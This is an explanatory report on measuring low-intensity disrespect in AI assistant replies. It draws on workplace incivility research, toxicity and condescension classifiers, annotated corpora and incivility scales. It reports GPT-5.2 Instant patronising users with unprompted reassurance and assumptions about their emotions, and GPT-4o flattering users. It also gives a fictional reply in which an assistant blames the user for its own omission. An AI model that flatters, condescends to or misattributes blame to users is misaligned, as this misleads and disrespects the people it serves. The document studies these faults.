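# Measuring subtle disrespect in the replies of AI assistants

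## What is low-intensity disrespect, and why look for it in AI assistants?

Low-intensity disrespect is wording or conduct that slights someone so mildly that people can dispute whether it was intended, and often whether it happened at all. A colleague might sigh during someone's presentation, or explain something to them as if to a child. Replies from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude strike some users the same way when they talk down to them, brush their question aside, or treat an ordinary question as a sign that something is wrong with them. Such replies need not contain insults or swear words, so software that screens text for abuse has little to detect.

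Psychologists have studied this kind of conduct in workplaces since the late 1990s, calling it incivility. Their work is about people slighting other people, and some parts of it apply to machine-written text more easily than others.

### The 1999 definition

Andersson and Pearson (1999), in *Tit for tat?*, introduced the concept of workplace incivility and a theory of how one slight can provoke another. They defined incivility as "low-intensity deviant behavior with ambiguous intent to harm the target" that is "in violation of workplace norms for mutual respect".

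Low intensity separates incivility from bullying and aggression. In *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, Yao, Lim and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of 105 samples with 51,008 participants. They give insensitive remarks, glaring and ignoring someone as typical cases of incivility, and contrast them with physical intimidation and grave humiliation. Although incivility is mild, the research they review links it with reduced well-being, lower job satisfaction and a stronger wish to quit.

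A single act may also be the wrong thing to grade. In *Will They Strike Back?*, Notelaers, Itzkovich and colleagues (2026) sorted 204 Israeli employees by how often they experienced uncivil acts. About 9% experienced them more than occasionally, and Notelaers and colleagues argue that such frequent exposure probably no longer counts as low intensity. Similarly, an assistant's "take a breath" is trivial once but may not be if it opens every third answer.

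Ambiguous intent means that the target cannot tell whether the other person meant harm. Yao and colleagues give the example of an employee who jokes about a colleague's clumsiness, perhaps to wound and perhaps just to be funny. They argue that the doubt is itself harmful, because the target broods over why it happened and has little evidence to show a manager. With an AI assistant, people also disagree about whether it has intentions at all. It is unclear whether users would brood in the same way, since they may find a remark easier to shrug off when it comes from a machine.

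The last part of the definition, the breach of a norm, assumes a workplace where people share a sense of how colleagues treat each other. AI assistants are too new to have many settled customs, but their developers have written norms down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave. The faults it lists include lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance, using preachy or paternalistic wording, and being condescending about users' ability to make informed decisions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, reproduces a rule against "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language" that also warns against over-explaining and diagnosing.

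These norms depend on what the user wants. In one *SpecEval* example, a short, balding professor asks the assistant for a roast. The good answer mocks the professor's height and hairline, and the bad answer is a polite refusal. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to ignore a business customer's instructions to demean users "in ways they would not want". The same sentence can therefore break the norm in one conversation but not in another, so anyone who scores a reply without seeing the request will get some cases wrong.

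Several neighbouring terms overlap with incivility. Toxicity is the usual label for overtly rude or hostile text. A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that a classifier gives a text, usually as an estimate of the share of people who would call it toxic. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. Condescension means treating someone as less able, knowledgeable or stable than they are. It can be a form of incivility, and *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) describes it as often unconscious and, unlike toxic language, not overtly aggressive. Contempt is the attitude that someone is beneath consideration, which wording may express or only seem to. A microaggression is a small, often unintended slight that conveys a demeaning view of a marginalised group, whereas anyone can be the target of incivility.

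### The case of GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its Instant version, which handled most everyday conversations in ChatGPT, soon became known for soothing people who were not upset. The best-known example is a reply to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". It began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then gave a sensible enough account of the city, covering the gender ratio, long working hours and residents who plan to leave. Near the end, it assured the user that none of this made them unlovable and offered to "diagnose this properly".

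Reddit users said such replies made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions over the therapeutic tone, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. The news site VOI reported a more specific complaint in *GPT-5.3 Instant Appointment Stop Speech "Calm, You're Just Fine"*, that the replies were condescending, as though the program had drawn conclusions about the user's mental state without any basis.

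On 3 March 2026 OpenAI replaced the model. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), conceded that the old tone could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard tests developers use to compare models. The announcement reports that on questions in fields such as medicine and law, the new model produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) with web search and 19.7% fewer without. But the announcement itself gives no figures for tone, only user feedback and pairs of sample replies.

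The difference between the two dating replies is less clear-cut than OpenAI suggests. The new reply opens by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that it usually isn't because something is wrong with them, although OpenAI says the new model "jumps straight into the answer". It later includes the heading "You might not be the problem" and the words "Not a personal failure". It also describes what the user tends to want from a relationship and mentions the user's coming move to New York, neither of which was in the question (ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, which may explain this). The biggest change is in the opening, where "you" became "them". That may well be enough to stop the reply from offending, but a crude measure such as counting reassurances would miss it, because the new reply has about as many as the old.

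OpenAI tests how well its models follow its published rules, including those on personality and tone. It reports overall compliance of 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 82% for the earlier GPT-5 Instant. That figure combines tone with everything else in the rules, so a model could score higher while becoming more patronising.

An earlier episode may show why testing misses such things. In 2025 users complained that an update to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had the opposite fault of flattering them, and Fortune observed that the company seemed to have missed this in testing. A commentator quoted in the article thought that people comparing two replies side by side probably prefer the more flattering one, and that users come to hate flattery only when it is everywhere. The same could be true of reassurance, since a tester who reads "you're not broken" once may find it kind.

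None of this shows how common the problem was. Measuring prevalence, the share of all replies that are disrespectful by some stated criterion, requires a sample of ordinary replies rather than complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* noted at the model's launch that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and that unhappy users are louder than the rest. The stock phrases had also become memes, according to Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*, so some of the later complaints may echo earlier ones.

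The matter remained unsettled after the replacement. By June 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5 Instant and was adjusting its conversational manner again, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. A user of OpenAI's own forum, in a post titled *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, blamed an update of 28 May for "patronizing, forced phrases". One complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI's rules contain a phrase very similar to the one the user picked out, "I understand why you think that way".

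### Three example replies

Three replies will serve as test cases from here on, each under a fixed name.

In *the reassurance reply*, the real example, GPT-5.2 Instant answers the question about dating with "First of all — you're not broken". This may be kind to someone who has had a miserable year of first dates, but if the user is only curious about the city, it implies a fear they never voiced and plants the idea by denying it. The effect depends on the user's state, and the one-line question gives little clue to that.

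In a fictional example, a user asks how to keep the top row of a spreadsheet in view while scrolling, receives a long answer, and then asks which menu the option is in. The assistant replies: "As I already explained, it's in the View menu. Choose Freeze, then 1 row." Some readers will take "As I already explained" as a neutral reference to the earlier message, while others will take it as a reprimand for not paying attention. If the earlier message named the menu, the phrase is true and perhaps impatient. If it did not, the assistant has blamed the user for its own omission. A reader who sees only the final reply cannot tell which happened.

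In *The blunt correction*, which is also fictional, a user mentions in passing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the assistant replies, "That's wrong. The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." The reply is correct but curt. One reader finds it rude, while another likes that it has no padding and might resent a gentler version as a waste of time.

Written definitions tend to support the second reader's view. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines an impolite assistant by an "unnecessarily demeaning or inconsiderate stance toward the user", and explicitly excludes "mere brevity or directness". OpenAI's published rules (2025) include an example in which a user claims that the Earth is flat. The unacceptable answer begins with an apology and then declares that the assistant "cannot agree with or endorse" the claim. An acceptable answer notes that some people believe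 it, gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brings it up. If the user insists, the assistant may also reply with one brisk sentence that stands by the consensus and declines to argue. Under these rules, then, neither surface courtesy nor brevity determines whether a reply is acceptable.

Softer wording can also sound patronising. Later in the same example, when the user points out that the horizon looks flat, OpenAI approves a reply that starts "I understand why you'd feel that way". The forum user cited nearly the same phrase as an example of GPT-5.5 Instant being patronising. The phrase may become grating with repetition, or OpenAI and the forum user may judge it differently.

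The result of a study can depend on where it draws the line between blunt and rude. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classified the tone in which users address the AI. It counted 81.5% of conversations as blunt, meaning terse commands without softening, and 0.9% as rude, meaning dismissive, condescending or hostile. Combining the two categories would give 82.4%, about ninety times the share for rudeness alone. These figures are for users, but a study of assistants' replies would also have to decide where to draw the line.

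### The vocabulary of measurement

A construct is an abstract quality that researchers want to measure, such as intelligence, job satisfaction or disrespect. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, here usually the judgments of raters. In this report, a rater is a person who scores a reply addressed to someone else. Unlike the recipient, a rater has to imagine how a stranger would react to being told "you're not broken."

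A reliable measure is consistent, so the same reply should get about the same score next week as today. Agreement between raters is one form of reliability, but raw percentages exaggerate it when what the raters are looking for is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of replies at random, without reading them. Both will pass 90.25% of the replies and both will flag 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% by chance alone. Researchers therefore often report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two attentive raters agree on 93% of the replies and each flag 5%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

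A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. A count of the exclamation marks in a reply is the same every time, but it is almost no indication of respect. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, and researchers gather evidence for it indirectly. Yao and colleagues reasoned that if incivility is a real and distinct construct, different incivility questionnaires should correlate strongly with each other, moderately with measures of other mistreatment such as ostracism, and weakly with unrelated features of a job such as workload. They report extensive support for the construct. But Notelaers and colleagues conclude from their Israeli sample and a Belgian one of 1,352 people that incivility and bullying look like two ends of one continuum. The pooled evidence from Yao and colleagues is much broader, but researchers still dispute the boundary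 between incivility and bullying even for conduct between people, where the questionnaires have been used for two decades.

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a score is unaffected by things it should not measure. For disrespect, those include bluntness and refusal, so a measure that marks down every short answer or every "no" is measuring something else. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar failure in research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to users' views at the expense of its own judgment. Researchers have looked for sycophancy partly through signs such as validation and positivity. Isley and colleagues edited people's answers to moral dilemmas to make them more receptive, meaning more engaged with the other person's view, without changing their conclusions. The existing method then classified the edited answers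 as more sycophantic.

In a preregistered experiment from the same paper, Isley and colleagues had participants compare answers of equal substance. Participants preferred the more receptive answers and thought users would be more likely to listen to them. A blunt correction can therefore have drawbacks without being disrespectful, so asking people which reply they prefer will not separate bluntness from disrespect.

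Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gives the full instructions for one. The judge reads a question and an answer and labels the tone. One label covers supportive replies, described as encouraging and validating. Another covers patronising replies, which assume low competence and talk down to the user. The reassurance reply seems to fit the first description, but the people who complained about it heard the second. The judge must choose exactly one label, so the score won't show that the reply could also be read the other way.

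## What do toxicity and condescension classifiers catch, and what do they miss?

A classifier is a program trained on human-labelled examples to sort texts into categories or score them. The most widely used classifiers for disrespect measure toxicity. They give high scores mainly to insults, swearing and other openly hostile wording, and low scores to condescending text. Researchers have also built classifiers for condescension and politeness, but trained them mostly on news stories and forum posts. Those classifiers may not work as well on an AI assistant's replies, which are a different kind of text.

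### How a toxicity score is made

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, became the standard toxicity classifier after its launch in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 but stopped handling new requests for access after February, so new studies need another tool.

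The method will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had labelled in much the same way, so the steps below apply to both.

To build a toxicity classifier, people first rate comments. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw collected these ratings for its classifier, Perspective. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. The public definition, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, is narrower because a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone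 leave. A curt remark that wouldn't make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the raters' instructions but not under the public definition.

Next, Jigsaw turns the ratings into one number per comment. According to Google's later documentation, which the moderation tool ModsysML reproduces on its website, three to ten raters judge whether a comment is toxic. The label is the share who say yes, so if six out of ten do, it is 0.6. A neural network then trains on millions of labelled comments to predict that share from the wording alone, which lets it score texts that nobody has rated.

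Finally, whoever uses the classifier chooses a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as toxic. Google's documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment. It also gives the example of a website with few moderators, which might publish everything below 0.9 and review the rest by hand.

### Why a low score does not mean a mild slight

Google's documentation, as a user quotes it in a discussion on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as an example of a comment that might score 0.8. This score means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. It does not measure severity, as Rieder and Skop also point out. By the same logic, a score of 0.3 means that about three in ten raters would object to a comment, not that the comment is mildly toxic.

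When a comment's toxicity label is the share of raters who call it toxic, the label depends on how many people object and hardly at all on how strongly. Suppose ten raters all find "Do try to keep up" slightly rude, but none would call it toxic. Its label is 0. A vicious remark in slang that only three of them understand gets 0.3. If the raters had been a little stricter about the first remark, its label could have jumped to 1, the same as for a death threat.

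Lowering Perspective's toxicity threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 adds texts that fewer people object to. Some of these may be mild slights. Others will be texts the model is uncertain about, which is how Google's documentation describes scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Others will be harmless. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity, and that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. A researcher who treated everything above 0.3 as low-intensity disrespect would therefore count uncertain and harmless texts along with the slights.

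A score of 0.3 may mean that fewer than three raters in ten would call a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say the scores do not correspond to agreement among raters, because Jigsaw adjusted them against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike any real collection. The effect could be large. If 0.3 is the correct probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are, the odds are 3 to 7. In a collection where only one comment in a hundred is toxic, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 99, and the probability falls to about 0.4%. The score is supposed to mean three raters in ten, but anyone who relies on that reading should first check it against raters' answers on their own texts.

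When people disagree about whether a slight happened, a prediction that three in ten would take offence may be more useful than a yes or no, which is one reason to keep the full label distribution. The problem with toxicity scores is that Jigsaw asked raters about toxicity rather than subtle disrespect, and showed them comments without the surrounding conversations.

Some of Perspective's technical limits also matter more for assistants than for forum comments. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation did not mention. GPT-5.2 Instant's offer to "diagnose this properly" came near the end of a long answer about dating, well past the cutoff. Scores also vary by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

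Comparisons over time are unreliable too, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. RealToxicityPrompts is a standard set of text openings for testing language models. When researchers rescored it with a later version of the classifier, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. If a developer reports that its new assistant is less toxic than last year's, the difference could come from a change in the classifier.

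### Toxicity as a stand-in for incivility

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) measure incivility with toxicity scores, which they describe as common practice. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and compared the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. After the release, toxicity scores from Detoxify fell by about enough to move the median comment to the 20th percentile. A second measure, of how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", also fell. They conclude that political discussion became more civil.

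Both scores measure hostility, so they would still have fallen if people had begun to write with ChatGPT's help and their comments had become calmer but more patronising. The decline in hostility may well be real, since it also appears in comments that probably had no AI help. But the study doesn't show whether condescension fell, rose or stayed the same, and language models seem especially likely to produce text that is condescending without being hostile.

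Researchers have also compared the scores with human judgments of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gervais and colleagues (2025) on tweets from the US Congress, in which Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

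An F1 of 0.33 could mean, for instance, that only a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and that two thirds of the uncivil tweets went unflagged. This was the best F1 at any threshold, so lowering the threshold would not have improved it.

The evidence on condescension is more direct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PclGPT*, ran Perspective on collections of hate speech and of patronising text in English and Chinese. The patronising texts scored far lower in both languages, which they attribute to the lack of explicit attacking vocabulary.

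Part of the problem is that "incivility" means different things in different fields. Workplace psychologists reserve it for low-intensity conduct of ambiguous intent. Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, use it to cover toxicity, aggression and personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. For each of these three labels, all the raters agreed on somewhere between 48% and 59% of the comments. Slights whose existence people dispute would not produce unanimity that often, unless most of the comments were plainly harmless. (They were: only 11.5% counted as toxic.)

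Researchers in political communication distinguish incivility, which is a rude tone, from intolerance, which concerns content. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 2,030 internet memes from a standard hate-speech dataset. It defines incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, or an opinion whose intensity breaks social norms. It defines intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice or the use of stereotypes to disqualify a group.

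Incivility and intolerance often occur together, but not always. About 31% of the memes were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, and 6% expressed intolerance in civil language. Two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on incivility after holding a calibration session and relabelling memes on which they disagreed. Agreement between either expert and a trained non-expert was only 0.38 or 0.39. Rudeness of tone is hard to label consistently, even in material selected for being hateful or close to it.

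The distinction explains how polite text can be harmful, but it doesn't clearly cover condescension from an assistant. The reassurance reply has a warm tone and attacks no group, so it would probably be in the half of texts that count as civil and tolerant. The "As I already explained" reply might count as uncivil if a rater reads it as dismissive.

### Corpora of subtler speech

Several groups have collected examples of less obvious disrespect. The Stanford Politeness Corpus (2013) contains about 11,000 requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five crowdworkers rated the politeness of each request. Classifiers trained on the corpus pick up cues such as thanks, greetings and hedges, but a patronising reply may contain many of these too.

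Voigt and colleagues (2017) studied how respectfully police officers in Oakland, California, spoke to drivers at 981 traffic stops. Raters judged a sample of the officers' remarks, each shown with what the driver had just said, and the researchers used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones. The setting is closer to an assistant's than most, since an officer with some authority is addressing one particular person. The study also shows that a classifier that misjudges some sentences can still detect a difference between two groups' averages, if its errors are similar for both.

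The Unhealthy Comments Corpus (2020) contains about 44,000 reader comments from a Canadian newspaper. Raters marked "dismissive" and "condescending" separately from "hostile". Perspective's main scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but not dismissiveness or condescension.

TalkDown (2019) is a dataset about condescension between two people. Wang, Li and colleagues describe it as about 74,000 pairs of Reddit comments and replies, labeled condescending, not condescending or unsure. TalkDown found examples by searching for replies that accused the earlier comment of being condescending. The examples therefore often started with a complaint from the recipient, whereas most other corpora rely entirely on raters.

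The most heavily used corpus, *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), contains 10,637 paragraphs about vulnerable groups, taken from news stories in 20 English-speaking countries. Each paragraph includes a keyword such as "homeless", "refugee" or "poor families". Two expert annotators marked every paragraph as condescending, borderline or not condescending, and a third settled the cases where one chose "condescending" and the other "not condescending".

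They then sorted the condescending passages into seven categories. Several concern pity or charity and have little to do with assistants, but users do complain about two of the others. Presupposition is treating something as certain without enough information. Authority voice is speaking on behalf of a group or advising its members about their own situation, as in "Accepting their situation is the first step to having a normal life". Annotators agreed least on authority voice, with a score of 48%, compared with 67% for the category they agreed on most.

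The two main annotators gave the same label to 86% of the paragraphs, but most paragraphs were plainly not condescending, so much of this agreement could be expected by chance. When Pérez-Almendros and colleagues corrected for chance, kappa was 0.41. It rose to 0.61 when they left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline. The 0.41 figure is more relevant to low-intensity disrespect, where the borderline cases are the main interest. The annotators flatly contradicted each other on 590 paragraphs, which is a lot given that only 995 are labeled condescending in the finished corpus.

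The corpus also leaves out openly offensive text, because its definition requires the author's superiority to be concealed behind a friendly or compassionate approach. A classifier that learned this definition perfectly would ignore most of what a toxicity classifier flags, so neither can replace the other. A reply that is merely dismissive could still score low on both.

### How well the classifiers do

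In 2022, SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, used the news corpus for a task in which entrants had to detect condescending paragraphs and then identify the category of condescension. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* describes a small detection system that uses BERT, a language model from 2018. On 1,046 paragraphs that its developers had set aside, the system found about half of the 105 condescending ones, and about 43% of the paragraphs it flagged were not condescending, giving an F1 score of 0.53.

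Wang, Li and colleagues report much higher figures for PclGPT, a language model that they trained specifically to detect condescension: an F1 of 0.81 on the news corpus and 0.89 on TalkDown. These are not comparable with 0.53. For some models in their results, F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single category, so the figures must be averages over the condescending and non-condescending texts. Averaging flatters a classifier when one category is easy. On data with the news corpus's proportions, a program that labelled every paragraph "not condescending" would score about 0.95 on that category and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.48. ChatGPT scored 0.47 on the news corpus and GPT-4 scored 0.54. (Both models are now several generations old.)

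Toxicity scores are easy to misread as measures of severity. To help train PclGPT, Wang, Li and colleagues converted Perspective's scores into the labels "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Without these labels, the F1 on the news corpus was about one point lower. The scores evidently carry some useful information, even though they don't measure severity.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer language models as classifiers, with very different results. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on identifying rude posts on the social network Bluesky. The models agreed with the network's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, while human moderators agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. When every human had called a post rude, the models agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

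Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, studied discussions between programmers, where toxicity often takes the form of dismissive remarks, passive aggression or condescending code reviews. They gave a large model 898 discussions that people had labelled. It correctly classified all 696 non-toxic discussions but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

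The different models and definitions may explain some of the gap between the two results, but the choice of texts probably explains a large part of it. The Bluesky definition includes crude language, and the sample left out replies to other people, where one would expect to find most condescension. The programmers' discussions consisted of people answering each other. Rahman and colleagues also trained a second program to predict where a smaller model's labels would be wrong. It relied most on signs of rising tension and subtle criticism, and very little on open hostility towards a person.

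### From forum posts to assistant replies

People wrote all the text in these corpora, and most of the corpora differ from an assistant's replies in who is speaking to whom. The news paragraphs are about homeless people or refugees and address a general audience. Annotators looked for language that separates "us" from "them", or that presents the author's community as saviours. An assistant, by contrast, says "you" to a person whose circumstances it mostly doesn't know. A classifier trained on the news corpus may have learned to associate condescension with words like "hope" and "struggle" in stories about poverty, and it is hard to predict how it would classify an answer to a question about spreadsheets.

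TalkDown avoids this problem because its comments are addressed to someone. However, Wang, Li and colleagues gave the model each comment together with the reply it received, and a reply that complains of condescension may reveal the correct label. This could explain some of the high scores. A developer screening an assistant's replies would not have this clue, because the screening has to happen before the user complains.

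Condescending forum users are also often sarcastic or openly irritated, while assistants are almost uniformly polite. Some of this politeness comes from training against these same classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind used the Perspective classifier to remove toxic text from training data, and that researchers then used it to grade the models trained on such data. A model trained this way will tend to score well, and any disrespect left in its replies is likely to be a kind that the classifier doesn't flag.

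A classifier's flags are less reliable when condescension is rare. The BERT system above wrongly flagged about 4% of the acceptable paragraphs, which is tolerable when one paragraph in ten is condescending. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 assistant replies, of which 100 were condescending, it would find about 50 of those and wrongly flag about 420 others, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. A developer who counted the flags would estimate the prevalence at almost 5% when it was 1%. Researchers can correct for known error rates, but they would first have to measure them on assistant replies.

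### Likely results for the three example replies

The table below gives predictions, based on what each kind of classifier learned from. They are not test results.

| Classifier trained on | The reassurance reply | "As I already explained" | The blunt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity votes | Very low score | Low score | Low score, perhaps the highest of the three |
| Politeness ratings | Polite | Neutral or slightly impolite | Impolite |
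| Condescension in news stories | Might flag it | Unlikely to flag it | Unlikely to flag it |
| Condescension on Reddit | Might flag it | Likely to flag it | Might flag it |

None of the replies contains an insult or a swear word, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass all three at any ordinary threshold. It might score the blunt correction as slightly more toxic than the others because of the phrase "That's wrong". A politeness classifier would probably also rank the blunt correction last, since it has no greeting, thanks or hedge. Yet it is the reply most likely to be excused under written definitions of impoliteness. Training an assistant to improve either score could produce more replies like the reassurance reply.

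The news classifier has the best chance of flagging the reassurance reply for a relevant reason. "You're not broken" presupposes a fear and responds to it with compassion, and the corpus has categories for both presupposition and compassion. But the classifier learned these patterns from stories about groups and would have to recognise them in a remark to one person.

A classifier trained on TalkDown would probably flag "As I already explained" whether or not the assistant had already given the explanation, because people on Reddit complain about phrases like this. Adding the assistant's earlier message to the input might not help, because the classifier learned which wording people call condescending. To judge the reply, it would also have to check whether "already explained" is true.

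## Can workplace incivility scales be adapted to assistant replies?

Workplace incivility scales are questionnaires in which employees report how often colleagues have slighted them, for instance by talking down to them or doubting their judgment. Unlike toxicity classifiers, they cover mild conduct, and the answers come from the person treated that way. An assistant can do many of the things these scales list, so they are a good source of criteria for scoring replies. However, the research behind them is about people recalling months or years at work, so it doesn't show that the items would work for scoring a single reply.

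### The Workplace Incivility Scale

The most widely used incivility questionnaire began as an addition to a survey on sexual harassment. In the mid-1990s, a task force on gender bias in the US federal courts engaged a team of psychologists, who proposed to study harassment. The task force agreed, but said that incivility was just as much of a problem. According to *Researching Rudeness*, a history of the field by Cortina, Kabat-Farr and colleagues, the team then talked to lawyers, judges and court staff and wrote some questions about rudeness, thinking they could at least serve as "filler items" in the harassment survey.

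The questions became the Workplace Incivility Scale (WIS). Cortina and three colleagues published the first results in *Incivility in the workplace* (2001). Of 1,180 public-sector employees, 71% reported some incivility in the previous five years. The team had wanted to ask about only one or two years, but the task force insisted on five because some members expected rudeness to be rare in a federal court.

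The original WIS has seven items, ranging from condescension to prying into personal matters (the table below paraphrases them all). For each one, employees say how often a superior or coworker has treated them that way, from never (0) to most of the time (4). Researchers should sum or average the answers, according to the University of Michigan's *Workplace Incivility Scale* page. A longer version from 2013 has twelve items and covers one year.

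In *Introducing a Swedish translation of the Workplace Incivility Scale*, Schad, Torkelson and colleagues (2014) gave the scale's seven items to white-collar employees at one company, and 266 took part. The average total score was 3.58 out of 28. The most frequent complaint was that someone had not listened to the employee or had shown no interest in their opinion, with an average of 0.88. Doubts about the employee's judgment were second, at 0.64.

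Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether the items measure one thing or several. It looks for groups of items, called factors, whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Schad and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the Swedish answers well by one measure and rather poorly by another, and concluded that one factor was enough.

They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, close to the 0.89 of the original. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. For a scale with k items,

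α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how much respondents differ from one another. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If people who report one kind of slight tend to report the others too, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum. In the Swedish data, the seven item variances add up to 4.69 and the variance of the total is 19.36, so alpha is 7/6 × (1 − 4.69/19.36), or 0.88.

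Alpha also rises with the number of items in a scale. The average correlation between items in the Swedish version was 0.52. At that average, four items would give an alpha of about 0.81 and thirteen about 0.93. Yao and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.88 across the incivility scales in their meta-analysis, so these scales are generally consistent. But a high alpha, like other evidence of reliability, doesn't show what the items measure.

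### Other scales, including two for e-mail

*Development and Validation of the Uncivil Workplace Behavior Questionnaire* (Martin and Hine, 2005) used five samples totaling 368 Australian employees. The questionnaire (UWBQ) has four factors: hostility, invasion of privacy, exclusion and gossip. All four had high internal consistency, and the structure held up in a sample kept back to test it. Researchers can therefore report four scores instead of one, which is useful because some factors apply to assistant replies much better than others.

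Matthews and Ritter (2016) instead cut the WIS to four items. Nixon, Arvan and Spector (2021) report in *Will the real mistreatment please stand up?* that the pair kept items that worked similarly for men and women and that people rated as only modestly harmful and only modestly intentional. Those ratings tie the items to the definition of incivility, which few other scales do.

Lim and Teo (2009) wrote a scale for what they called cyber incivility, mostly in e-mails from a supervisor. Some of its thirteen items describe active slights, such as sarcastic comments between paragraphs or writing in capitals to shout. Others describe passive ones, such as not replying, or replying without answering the question. E-mails, like an assistant's replies, are text written to one person, so this scale is closer to those replies than the WIS is.

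It also has problems, which McCarthy, Pillai and colleagues (2019) describe in *From Cyber to E-Mail Incivility*. Several items are double-barrelled, meaning that they combine two questions. One covers both whether the supervisor paid little attention to a statement and whether the supervisor showed little interest in an opinion, and the answers may differ. Other items, such as one about demeaning or derogatory remarks, may be too severe to count as incivility. The WIS also has both kinds of item.

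McCarthy and colleagues tested the scale on 112 American crowdworkers. The seven active items clearly belonged together. The six passive items did not, and were about as closely related to other scales in the survey, including one on plans to leave the job, as to each other. A sample of 112 is small for this analysis, but the split falls exactly between the active and passive items, so it is probably not due to chance. Overlooking someone and insulting them may be too different to combine into one score.

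McCarthy and colleagues also built a replacement from interviews with managers about rude e-mails. It has thirteen items and an alpha of 0.94, but two of their decisions would cause problems if it were applied to assistants. They dropped the items about replying without reading the original message carefully, which may be one of the most common failings in assistants, because these items lowered the scale's reliability. They also kept items about e-mails that are "brisk in tone" and e-mails without pleasantries, and an assistant could improve its score on both by padding every answer.

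### A proposed adaptation

There are two ways to adapt these scales. One is to keep the questionnaire but ask about an assistant, so that users report how often it has talked down to them in the past month. The other is to turn the items into criteria that raters apply to replies. The first is a smaller change, but it would still need testing. Cortina and colleagues note that researchers developed and validated separate scales for incivility from customers and for incivility that people admit to.

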